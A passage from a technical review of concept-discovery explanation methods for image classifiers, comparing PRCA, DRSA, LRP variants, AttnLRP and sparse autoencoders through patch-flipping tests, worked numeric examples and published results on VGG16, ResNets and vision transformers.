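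Even exact contributions don't predict how much the output changes when a concept is removed. With the same weights and $x = (3, 4)$, the neuron outputs 5, of which the second input contributes 3.2. Setting that input to zero also lowers the cosine, so the output drops by 3.92.

FaCT also explains a new network rather than an existing one. An ordinary ResNet has biases and different nonlinearities, so a user who wants FaCT's guarantees has to switch to a B-cos network and add the autoencoders. Both changes can reduce accuracy. FaCT's classifier doesn't receive any information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors can cause wrong predictions, whereas with an ordinary network they would affect only the explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet as competitive.

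## Do concepts chosen by relevance matter more to the prediction?

PRCA and DRSA search for subspaces with high relevance, so a high relevance score doesn't show that the network depends on what they find. An independent test requires changing something and measuring the effect on the output. Chormai and colleagues draw a heatmap for each subspace, remove the parts of the image that it marks as most relevant, and record how quickly the class score falls.

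The tests cover four networks. Two are versions of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, one from the TorchVision software library (VGG16-TV) and one from the NetDissect project (VGG16-ND). The others are NFNet-F0, also trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The ImageNet tests use every twentieth class, 50 in total, which rules out hand-picking favourable ones. The Places365 tests use only seven classes. The methods find their subspaces on training images, and the tests use separate validation images.

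### Scoring a heatmap by removing patches

The test is called patch-flipping:

1. Divide the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and rank them by relevance.
2. Remove the top patches and fill the gaps with an algorithm that extends the surrounding picture into them.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score, counting negative scores as zero.
4. Repeat with the next patches until none are left.

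The result is a curve that shows how the score falls as more of the image disappears. The area under the patch-flipping curve (AUPC) summarises it in one number:

$$\mathrm{AUPC} = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, \frac{f(x^{(\tau-1)}) + f(x^{(\tau)})}{2}$$

Here $f(x^{(\tau)})$ is the score after step $\tau$, and $w(\tau)$ is the share of patches that the step removes. Chormai and colleagues average the area over images and then over classes. A lower area is better, because a good ranking removes the important patches first.

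Suppose an image has four patches and a class score of 8. One heatmap's ranking gives the scores 8, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so its AUPC is 2. Another's gives 8, 7, 5, 1 and 0, so its AUPC is 4.25. The AUPC has the same units as the class score, so we can compare methods on one network but not across networks.

### One direction

For PRCA, Chormai and colleagues allow each method a single direction per class and draw the heatmap of the relevance that passes through it:

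| | VGG16-TV, LRP | VGG16-ND, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | VGG16-ND, Shapley | ResNet-18, LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary heatmap (whole layer) | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 5.56 | 3.80 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 5.85 | 3.89 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 6.93 | 3.98 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 8.06 | 4.81 |
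| Largest error bar | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

PRCA's direction scores better than the other three in every column. With LRP on ImageNet, its lead over PCA is many times the error bar. With Shapley values the lead shrinks to about 0.3, roughly the size of the error bars, and in the ResNet-18 it is 0.09 with an error bar of 0.42. If the error bars mainly reflect differences between classes, they overstate the uncertainty, because every method was tested on the same classes. Even so, the advantage of choosing directions by relevance rather than variance is clear only in the three ImageNet columns with LRP.

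In NFNet-F0, the direction PCA finds does worse than a random one. The PCA direction counted against the class on average, so its heatmap probably ranks many useful patches near the end.

PRCA also beats the ordinary heatmap on VGG16-TV with LRP. Chormai and colleagues suggest this is because inhibitory signals, which PRCA leaves out, hide mildly relevant features in the ordinary heatmap. But the difference is only 0.07 on VGG16-ND with LRP, and the ordinary heatmap does better in the other four columns, so leaving these signals out does not always help.

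The single channel is a weak baseline because class evidence in VGG16 usually passes through dozens of channels. Chormai and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions on VGG16-TV with LRP. PRCA scored best at every number, although a larger set of relevant channels also scored better than the ordinary heatmap.

### Several subspaces

To test DRSA, Chormai and colleagues extend patch-flipping to several heatmaps. Each subspace has its own ranking of patches. At each step, they remove the next patches in every ranking together.

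The extended score improves when the heatmaps highlight different places. Suppose two of four patches, A and B, contribute 4 points each to a score of 8. If both rankings put A first and B second, the scores are 8, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the area is 2. If one ranking starts with A and the other with B, the first step removes both patches, and the area is 1. The area is calculated over steps down the rankings rather than the number of patches removed.

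With four subspaces, the results are:

| | VGG16-TV, LRP | VGG16-ND, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | VGG16-ND, Shapley | ResNet-18, LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary heatmap | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 5.54 | 5.20 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 3.23 |
| Channels grouped by NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.03 | – | 3.30 | 3.03 | – |
| DSA (DRSA without relevance) | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.40 |
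| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.96 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.16 |
| Largest error bar | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Splitting the layer at random already improves the score from 5.97 to 4.07 on VGG16-TV with LRP. A random split doesn't find concepts, so much of this improvement probably comes from removing patches from four rankings at once. Random subspaces are therefore a fairer baseline here than the ordinary heatmap.

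DSA is the most informative comparison because it searches with activations instead of the context vectors but still uses relevance to draw the heatmaps. The difference between the two methods therefore isolates the effect of relevance on the search.

On VGG16-TV with LRP, DSA improves on random subspaces by 0.87, and DRSA improves on DSA by another 0.39. Activations alone therefore account for about 70% of the total improvement. They account for a little under half with Shapley values on the same network, and for all of it on NFNet-F0, where DSA and DRSA both score 1.96. DRSA never does worse than DSA, but its lead is no larger than the error bar in the two Shapley columns and on the ResNet-18.

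The remaining baselines use human labels. NetDissect compares the regions where a channel is most active with labelled objects, parts and textures, and gives the channel the label that overlaps most. It normally requires a minimum overlap, but Chormai and colleagues removed the minimum so that every channel received a label. In the VGG16-TV layer they used, only 51 of the 114 labels meet the usual threshold, so the baseline includes many poor matches. With Shapley values, NetDissect does worse than random subspaces.

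For the ResNet-18, the label-based baseline is Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which splits the class weights among directions learned from labelled images. IBD scored 2.57, compared with 2.16 for DRSA.

DRSA also generally, but not always, beat DSA in three layers of VGG16 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 subspaces. Compared with the ordinary heatmap, DRSA improved the score most for zebras, followed by drilling platforms and steam locomotives.

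### Does separating heatmaps separate concepts?

Chormai and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps separate without removing anything from the images. If $R_{pk}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ through subspace $k$, their separability score for one image is

$$\sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk}$$

Two identical heatmaps, (2, 2) and (2, 2), have a separability of 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. The heatmaps (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a separability of 8 − 4 = 4.

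DRSA's separability on NFNet-F0 is 1.94, compared with 1.13 for DSA and 0.14 for random subspaces. DRSA and DSA therefore produce different heatmaps on this model, but their patch-flipping scores are equal, so DRSA's higher separability didn't make the class score fall any faster.

A high separability can also come from relevances that cancel. The heatmaps (6, −2) and (−2, 6) add up to the same ordinary heatmap as (4, 0) and (0, 4), but their separability is 12 − 4 = 8. DRSA's objective ignores negative relevance, so it doesn't penalize this cancellation.

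Patch-flipping and separability both give better scores to concepts that appear in different parts of an image. This works for a basketball and a player's jersey, but a network may also use two patterns in the same place, such as the colour and the dots of a butterfly's wing. Even if two subspaces separated colour from dots perfectly, their heatmaps would overlap, and neither score would improve much.

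### Missing comparisons

In every column of both tables, the same attribution method is used to compute the context vectors and the heatmaps. PRCA might therefore find directions that suit LRP heatmaps in particular. The test is not circular, because the fall in the class score comes from the network rather than from LRP, but the result depends on both the subspace and the attribution method. Using Shapley values to find the subspaces and LRP to produce the heatmaps would help separate the two effects.

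The tests also leave out the main geometric methods, sparse subspace clustering (used in MCD) and non-negative matrix factorisation (used in ICE and CRAFT). The concepts these methods produce need not be orthogonal, but Chormai and colleagues adapted their virtual layer to include the directions from IBD, which aren't orthogonal either. The results therefore support DRSA over the same search without relevance, but don't establish that it beats commonly used methods.

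Removing patches tests whether a heatmap finds important parts of the image. Changing the activations and running the rest of the network would test a subspace more directly. When Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues kept only PRCA's leading directions in their distillation work, the network could at first recognise only two kinds of cat reasonably well. A direction can provide much of the positive evidence for a class without being enough to distinguish it from similar classes.

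Later comparisons by other groups don't fill these gaps. Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE, CRAFT and ACE, but not with PRCA or DRSA. ACE did substantially worse than the three factorisation methods in their concept insertion and deletion tests on a ResNet-34. But Elisha and colleagues found ACE slightly ahead of ICE on a ResNet-50, so even the ranking of the geometric methods depends on the test.

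Akash and colleagues compared FACE, CRAFT and ICE with their own method, LAD, on photographs of the retina, again without PRCA or DRSA. LAD uses a model that matches images with text to fix how much of each named concept an image contains, instead of learning the amounts from the activations. These are the averages over four disease classes, where higher is better:

| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE | LAD |
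| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept deletion | 0.455 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.954 |
| Concept insertion | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The methods have nearly the same accuracy and insertion scores, so only deletion separates them. In another experiment, Akash and colleagues replaced LAD's fixed amounts with amounts learned by ordinary matrix factorisation. Accuracy stayed at 1.000, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. A factorisation can therefore preserve every prediction and still poorly identify the concepts those predictions depend on. LAD's result also suggests that human language, and not only relevance, can guide a search towards influential concepts.

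### Relevance that forgets the class

Every relevance-based method has the weaknesses of the attribution method it uses. In the most serious criticism of LRP, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) argues that under some LRP rules, relevance becomes almost independent of the network's last layers, and therefore of the class it should explain.

Their main target is the $z^+$ rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. We can write one backward step of this rule as a matrix whose entries are the shares that each upper neuron gives to each lower neuron. Passing relevance through $n$ layers multiplies these matrices:

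$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, r_n$$

The matrices depend on the image but not on the class. Only the starting vector $r_n$ does.

Take two neurons per layer. In each step, the first upper neuron gives 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, while the second upper neuron gives 40% and 60%. We start with all the relevance on the first neuron to explain "cat" and all of it on the second to explain "dog":

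| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

After four layers, the two explanations agree to two decimal places. Each step mixes the two starting points with positive weights, which can only bring them closer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such weight matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change only the heatmap's overall scale or sign.

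Negative shares can keep the explanations for "cat" and "dog" distinct. Suppose the first upper neuron passes 2 times its relevance to the first lower neuron and −1 times to the second, and the second upper neuron does the reverse. After two such layers, the relevance is (5, −4) for "cat" and (−4, 5) for "dog". However, the values grow and increasingly cancel, which helps explain why heatmaps from rules with strong negative relevance look noisy.

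Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small network, VGG16 and a ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. They compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules.

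The basic LRP rule did not converge, because it is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, did not converge either, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. A rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 did converge, although it includes negative relevance.

### What this would do to context vectors

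Context vectors are relevance per unit of activation, so if the relevance no longer depends on the class, only the scale of the context vectors can still vary with the class. In the example, if the lower neurons have activations 2 and 1, the context vector after four layers is about (0.29, 0.43) for both "cat" and "dog".

PRCA would then find the same subspace in a set of zebra images whether it explained the zebra score or the lynx score. The subspace would probably still look like a zebra concept, because all the images show zebras, so inspecting its heatmaps wouldn't reveal the problem. One could detect it by comparing the subspaces for two class scores on the same images.

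How much the criticism affects a concept method depends on the rules above the layer where the method looks for concepts. For VGG16, Chormai and colleagues use LRP-γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. They set γ to 0.5 in the first two convolutional blocks, 0.25 in the third, 0.1 in the fourth, and 0 in the fifth and the final classification layers. They take their context vectors at the end of the fourth block, so relevance reaches that point only through layers with γ = 0.

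With γ = 0, LRP-γ is the basic rule. Apart from possible differences in the pooling layers, the VGG16 context vectors are therefore ordinary gradients, which don't have the convergence problem. The ResNet-18 also avoids it, because only averaging and one linear layer follow the chosen block. It is less clear whether NFNet-F0 does, because it uses γ = 0.1 in every layer and Sixt and colleagues didn't test LRP-γ.

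LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions below the fourth block of VGG16. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture, with the basic rule in the dense layers and rules that favour positive contributions in the convolutions. In VGG16, changing the class being explained could still change which broad regions of the heatmap were bright, but not the finer detail within them. If the same applies to LRP-γ, the broad location of the bright regions in a DRSA heatmap is better evidence about the prediction than the fine edges and textures, which people use to name the concept.

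CRP is more vulnerable to this problem because Achtibat and colleagues use the $z^+$ rule in most convolutional layers. The problem should be greatest for channels far from the output. Sixt and colleagues found that mixing rules didn't solve it in a ResNet-50.

Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of prototypes fits this pattern. On a ResNet-18, replacing LRP-ε with mixed rules made the prototypes more stable but worse at distinguishing related classes. Both effects would occur if the relevance vectors lost information about the class, although the experiment doesn't show that convergence caused them.

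### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, respond to a related test that Sixt and colleagues also used. The test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. Several of the paper's authors helped develop LRP, and two co-wrote the PRCA and DRSA paper.

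LRP does worse than gradient methods in tests that randomise the model's weights, but better in tests that cover parts of the image. One covering test replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. The class score fell faster with rankings from several variants of LRP than with rankings from the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

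One reason is that noise improves the result of the randomisation test. The test usually measures the similarity between the old heatmap $A$ and the new one $B$ with a formula that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for unrelated noise. A method that outputs random dots would therefore pass easily, and noisy gradients benefit in the same way.

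A second reason is that randomising weights may not change the network much. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, because a shortcut connection carried most of the signal around that layer. LRP's heatmap also barely changed, as it should if it reflects the network's behaviour. The part of the heatmap that passed through the randomised layer did change.

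Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that a group of small activations contributes more to a neuron than a group of large ones. If the groups are equal in size and the large activations are at least ten times the small ones, this limit is about 3%.

This defense of LRP also weakens the case for using relevance to find concepts. If strongly activated regions usually receive high relevance whatever the upper layers do, a search based on activations will find many of the same patterns as one based on relevance. That could be one reason DSA achieves so much of DRSA's improvement.

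Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour changes, but they recommend using randomisation only to check for any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't refute the argument about matrices. Sixt and colleagues also found nearly identical heatmaps for different classes in networks with their original weights, so shortcut connections and random weights can't explain that result.

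Covering parts of the image doesn't answer the question either. Sixt and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. A method that highlights the main object whichever class it is explaining would still score well when that object is covered. The same applies to patch-flipping, so PRCA's and DRSA's scores on that test don't show that their heatmaps are specific to the class.

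### Which rules are reliable?

Chormai and colleagues chose their attribution methods by patch-flipping ordinary heatmaps. They used five images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but only a tenth of these for Shapley values, which take much longer to compute:

| Network | LRP | Shapley value sampling | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
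| VGG16-TV | 5.78 | 4.91 | 6.18 | 7.08 | 8.32 |
| VGG16-ND | 4.91 | 4.64 | 6.23 | 6.24 | 7.85 |
| NFNet-F0 | 3.64 | 3.77 | 4.88 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

LRP and Shapley values did best on all three networks. Gradient times input did poorly, although the VGG16 context vectors are essentially gradients. These results are compatible because a context vector uses gradients only through the layers above it, while a heatmap uses gradients all the way down to the pixels, where they become much noisier.

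The choice of rule is also partly subjective. On NFNet-F0, γ = 0.01 scored slightly better than γ = 0.1 (3.54 against 3.64), but Chormai and colleagues chose 0.1 because its heatmaps were less noisy and easier to interpret. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main problem with modified LRP rules is that users have to tune the settings, or mix several rules, for each dataset.

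In newer work, Sarpong and Commey report that a mixture of rules across layers is usually more faithful than any single rule, though some rules can assign relevance to inputs that have no effect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from modified rules show which information in the image the network used, not how much each input contributed. If so, the heatmaps may still help locate a concept, but the sizes of the relevances, which PRCA and DRSA maximise, would be harder to justify.

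The basic rule's link to the gradient gives it a clearer meaning. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that computing the rule as gradient times input also avoids dividing by small numbers, so users no longer need to choose a stabilising term. For concept discovery, the evidence favours using the basic rule above the concept layer, where sensitivity to the class matters most, and using noise-reducing rules below that layer.

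### How much do the manipulated heatmaps show?

Attribution can also fail when someone tampers with an image. In the experiment on Tibetan terriers described earlier, the part of each manipulated LRP heatmap that passed through PRCA's first direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. The manipulation searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|E(x') - E_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda\, \|p(x') - p(x)\|^2$$

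Here $E(x')$ is the heatmap of the altered image, $E_{\text{target}}$ is the false heatmap, and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The first term moves the heatmap towards the false one, and the second keeps the prediction nearly the same. Chormai and colleagues rescaled the false heatmap to have the same total relevance as the original. They then compared the heatmaps by mean squared error over 50 validation images.

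Since the prediction hardly changes, the network must still be detecting evidence for a terrier somewhere, and PRCA's first direction seems to retain some of it. Its heatmap is closer to the original than to the false one, but may still differ substantially from the original. The average over 50 images is fairly precise for terriers in one layer of VGG16-TV, but doesn't show how much the result varies between classes. A single direction may work less well for a class such as zebra, where the evidence comes from several distinct patterns.

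The experiment also doesn't compare the relevance-based direction with any other. Any fixed direction limits what a heatmap can show, so PCA's first direction or a single relevant channel might resist the manipulation just as well. Repeating the experiment with those alternatives on the 50 ImageNet classes would show whether the resistance comes from relevance or from using a single fixed direction.

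## Do these methods work on vision transformers and with sparse autoencoders?

The tests of PRCA and DRSA all used convolutional networks, although SubDistill also applies PRCA to transformers. Many newer image models are vision transformers, in which a position in a hidden layer no longer reliably corresponds to a place in the image. Many researchers have replaced clustering and matrix factorisation with sparse autoencoders, which also find concepts by reconstructing activations.

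### What attention changes

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, has 14 × 14 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, so they resemble the feature vectors of a convolutional layer. It also has a class token, which starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches.

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each attention layer, token $j$ receives a weighted sum over all the tokens:

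$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i$$

The value $v_i$ is a vector computed from token $i$. The attention weight $A_{ji}$ sets how much $v_i$ contributes to the output for token $j$. The network computes these weights from the tokens themselves, and for each $j$ they sum to 1 over $i$.

A convolution combines neighbouring positions, but attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image, even in the first layer. If the weighted sum for a rock patch's token comes mostly from a patch on a crocodile's head, that token may mainly describe the head. An activation map for "crocodile head" would then highlight the rock.

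In the standard design, the final classification step uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the score. A geometric method could still find a grass concept in those patch tokens, but that concept's relevance would be exactly zero. The Swin transformer, on which Vielhaben and colleagues also ran MCD, instead averages its patch tokens, as a ResNet does with its spatial features.

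### Passing relevance through attention

The basic LRP rule assumes that activations are multiplied by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the image, an attention weight and a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 8, the product is 4. Gradient times input assigns 4 to the weight and another 4 to the value, so the total relevance is twice the product.

LayerNorm rescales each token to a standard mean and spread, so doubling every number in a token doesn't change its output. As a result, gradient times input sums to zero over LayerNorm's inputs, whatever the score. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its solution treats the attention weights as constants, which sends all the relevance to the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based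 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations also left out the layers between the attention steps.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, cover the whole network with a rule for each kind of step:

- **Attention products:** the weight and the value each receive half of the product's relevance, so both get 2 in the example.
- **Softmax, the function that makes the attention weights sum to 1:** relevance passes through a linear approximation around the actual input. The constant term of this approximation absorbs part of the relevance.
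- **LayerNorm and nonlinear functions:** each neuron's relevance passes through unchanged.
- **Ordinary linear layers:** LRP-ε applies as before.

The second rule lets an explanation include why a token attended to a particular patch, as well as what information it took from that patch. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes implementing AttnLRP as gradient times input with modified gradients at these steps, so one backward pass is enough. That pass also gives the relevance of every hidden neuron, which concept methods need.

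Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives on several language models and on vision transformers. However, *Revisiting LRP* argues that rules like AttnLRP's ignore the positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the input. The relevance that should go to position is then lost, which violates conservation.

### Concepts that a transformer can do without

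Akash and colleagues ran their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), on both kinds of network. LAD reverses the usual order of matrix factorisation by naming the concepts first:

1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.
2. LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the image. CLIP then scores how well each marked image matches each phrase, and these scores form a fixed matrix $S$.
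3. LAD looks for non-negative concept directions $W$ that bring $SW^\top$ as close as possible to the classifier's activations.
4. For a new image, LAD keeps $W$ and estimates the amounts of the concepts from the activations alone.

These steps don't use the class score. The concepts come from language, and reconstruction determines their directions. The percentages that LAD reports for each image are also shares of the reconstruction, so a concept could get a high percentage without influencing the prediction.

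The table gives the results on 500 ImageNet classes, where higher is better:

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34 | ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| ResNet-34 | CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-34 | FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| ResNet-34 | LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

On the ResNet-34, FACE beats LAD on deletion, probably because FACE can use directions that no phrase describes. On MobileNetV3-Large, a small network, LAD does better, scoring 0.946 to FACE's 0.781.

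For the ViT-B/16, Akash and colleagues decomposed the patch tokens just before the last layer and ran the rest of the network on the result. At face value, the insertion and deletion scores mean that the concepts are sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, since adding them gives the right class and removing them leaves the prediction intact. This can happen if the network holds the same evidence in two places. Here the second place is the class token, which has already collected information from the patches in earlier layers. LAD doesn't change the class token, so the classifier can still use that information after every patch concept has been removed.

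The same explanation undermines the insertion score. If accuracy stayed at 0.98 regardless of which concepts were present, average accuracy during insertion would be 0.98 and average loss during deletion would be 0.02, which are the reported values. Random concepts might then score just as well. Akash and colleagues warn that the deletion score is not comparable with those of convolutional networks, but the warning should also cover the insertion score.

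The concept maps are separate evidence of a problem. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Only some concepts defined by colour or texture, such as a banana's "yellow peel", were mapped to the right place. We would expect this pattern if attention had moved information between patches.

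A deletion score can also be low simply because the concepts miss important parts of the image. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD scored only 0.418 with a convolutional network because its concepts mostly traced the lesion's edge and missed the pigment patterns inside it.

Changing the class token itself has a much larger effect. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the class token after the last layer of a ViT-B/16, and another on the averaged activations of a ResNet-18. For each class, it picks the dictionary entry with the strongest average activation, then shrinks the classifier's weights on the channels that entry uses most. In the ResNet-18, suppressing the "church" entry reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Results were similar in the transformer. Choosing entries by activation was therefore enough to find influential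 ones, at least with ten very different classes. But the edit weakens everything that passes through the chosen channels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one entry.

### Computing relevance for a dictionary entry

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by minimising

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction, and $z$ lists how active each entry is. The second term keeps most entries at zero. Another version, called TopK, drops this term and keeps only the $k$ most active entries. For vision transformers, the training data can be patch tokens, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), or class tokens. In both cases the objective is geometric, and an entry earns its place by helping to describe the activations.

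Relevance can be computed after a sparse autoencoder is trained. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with 30,000 entries on CLIP's class token, keeping 64 active at a time. CLIP classifies an image by scoring it against texts such as "cabbage butterfly", and the score is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings. An entry's relevance is its activation times the gradient of this score, which estimates how much the score would fall if the entry were zero. The Logit Lens takes less compute, but it only measures how well the entry's direction matches the text, regardless of the image.

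An example without LayerNorm shows how they differ. Suppose two entries point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) with activations 3 and 4, and the text embedding is (0, 1). The image embedding is then (3, 4), and the score is 4/5 = 0.8.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit Lens | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| Actual fall in the score without the entry | −0.2 | 0.8 |

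Entry 1 is unrelated to the text, so the Logit Lens gives it 0. But entry 1 turns the embedding away from the text, so removing it raises the score to 1. Activation times gradient gets the sign right but badly underestimates the effect of entry 2. The estimate should be better with 64 active entries, because removing one changes the embedding less.

These relevances don't add up to the score. Changing the embedding's length doesn't change the cosine similarity, so the relevances sum to zero once we include the autoencoder's constant term and its reconstruction error. We can use them to rank entries, but they aren't shares of the score as in LRP.

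Dreyer and colleagues found that this ranking reflects CLIP's behaviour more faithfully than the Logit Lens does. They also found that highly relevant entries tend to be easier to interpret than less relevant ones. If that holds more widely, inspecting only the highly relevant entries would save work and avoid many of the confusing ones.

### Letting the output choose the entries

Scoring entries after training can't recover a pattern the dictionary never learned. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) addressed this in language models with gradient sparse autoencoders. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, so ordinary training tends to neglect patterns with small activations even if they strongly affect the output. In GPT-2, the effect of changing the activations by a fixed amount could vary by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on the direction of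 the change.

Their autoencoder changes how TopK selects the active entries:

$$K = \mathrm{TopK}\left(z + \beta\, z \circ \left|W_{\text{dec}}^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\right|\right)$$

$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to the activations, and multiplying it by $W_{\text{dec}}^\top$ gives the sensitivity of that error to each entry. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying each entry's activation by its sensitivity.

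Suppose a grass entry has activation 6 and sensitivity 0, a ball entry has activation 1 and sensitivity 3, and only one entry can stay active. Ordinary TopK keeps grass because its activation is higher. The new rule scores grass at 6 and ball at $1 + 3\beta$, so it keeps ball whenever $\beta$ is above 5/3. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000, which weights sensitivity very heavily.

Training still minimizes the reconstruction error. The gradient only determines which entries can take part in the reconstruction, and only those that take part are trained. FACE instead adds a penalty for changed predictions to the objective. Earlier work on language models tried such a penalty in autoencoders, but Olmo and colleagues report that the resulting entries seem to influence the output less than ordinary ones.

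With 32 entries active at a time, 34% of the gradient autoencoder's entries were inactive for long stretches of training, compared with 43% for TopK. Its reconstructions also disturbed the model's predictions slightly less. The largest difference came when Olmo and colleagues added single entries to the model's activations. On average, the words associated with an entry gained over five times as much probability as with TopK, while unrelated words gained less. The average was higher because fewer entries had no effect, not because the strongest entries had larger effects.

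Follow-up work has also focused on language models. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to identify an autoencoder's influential entries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains in rounds and scores each entry by activation times gradient. It ranks entries by the 99th percentile of their scores, so that one extreme case can't decide the order. The top entries keep their encoder weights in the next round, and the others are reinitialized.

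Applying the idea to image classifiers requires choosing which output to differentiate. When a classifier is confident and correct, its prediction error is close to zero, and so is the gradient of that error. Using the gradient of a class score or of a margin, as in SubDistill, would avoid this problem. The vision studies below don't use either gradient to train their dictionaries.

### Tracing entries back to pixels

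A token's position may not show where its information came from. To address this, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, pair each feature vector with a map of the pixels that produced it in a particular image, which they call its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). The map attributes the vector or dictionary entry to pixels, so it doesn't depend on where in the layer the activation occurs.

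For transformers, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on patch tokens from each layer of a CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and traced the entries back to the image with AttnLRP. One entry, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of background, but its iERF highlighted spilled pills. Another entry appears to represent the number three. Its active patches seemed arbitrary, but the iERFs highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third. Such mismatches between the active patch and the region the iERF highlights were rare in early layers and common in later ones.

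They tested the maps by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance and recording how quickly the entry's activation returned. AttnLRP did best, closely followed by Integrated Gradients. Ranking patches by the activation at their own position generally did worse. This is good evidence that attribution locates the patches that activate an entry better than an activation map does. But the test measures the entry's activation, not the class score, so it doesn't show whether any prediction depends on "despair" or "three".

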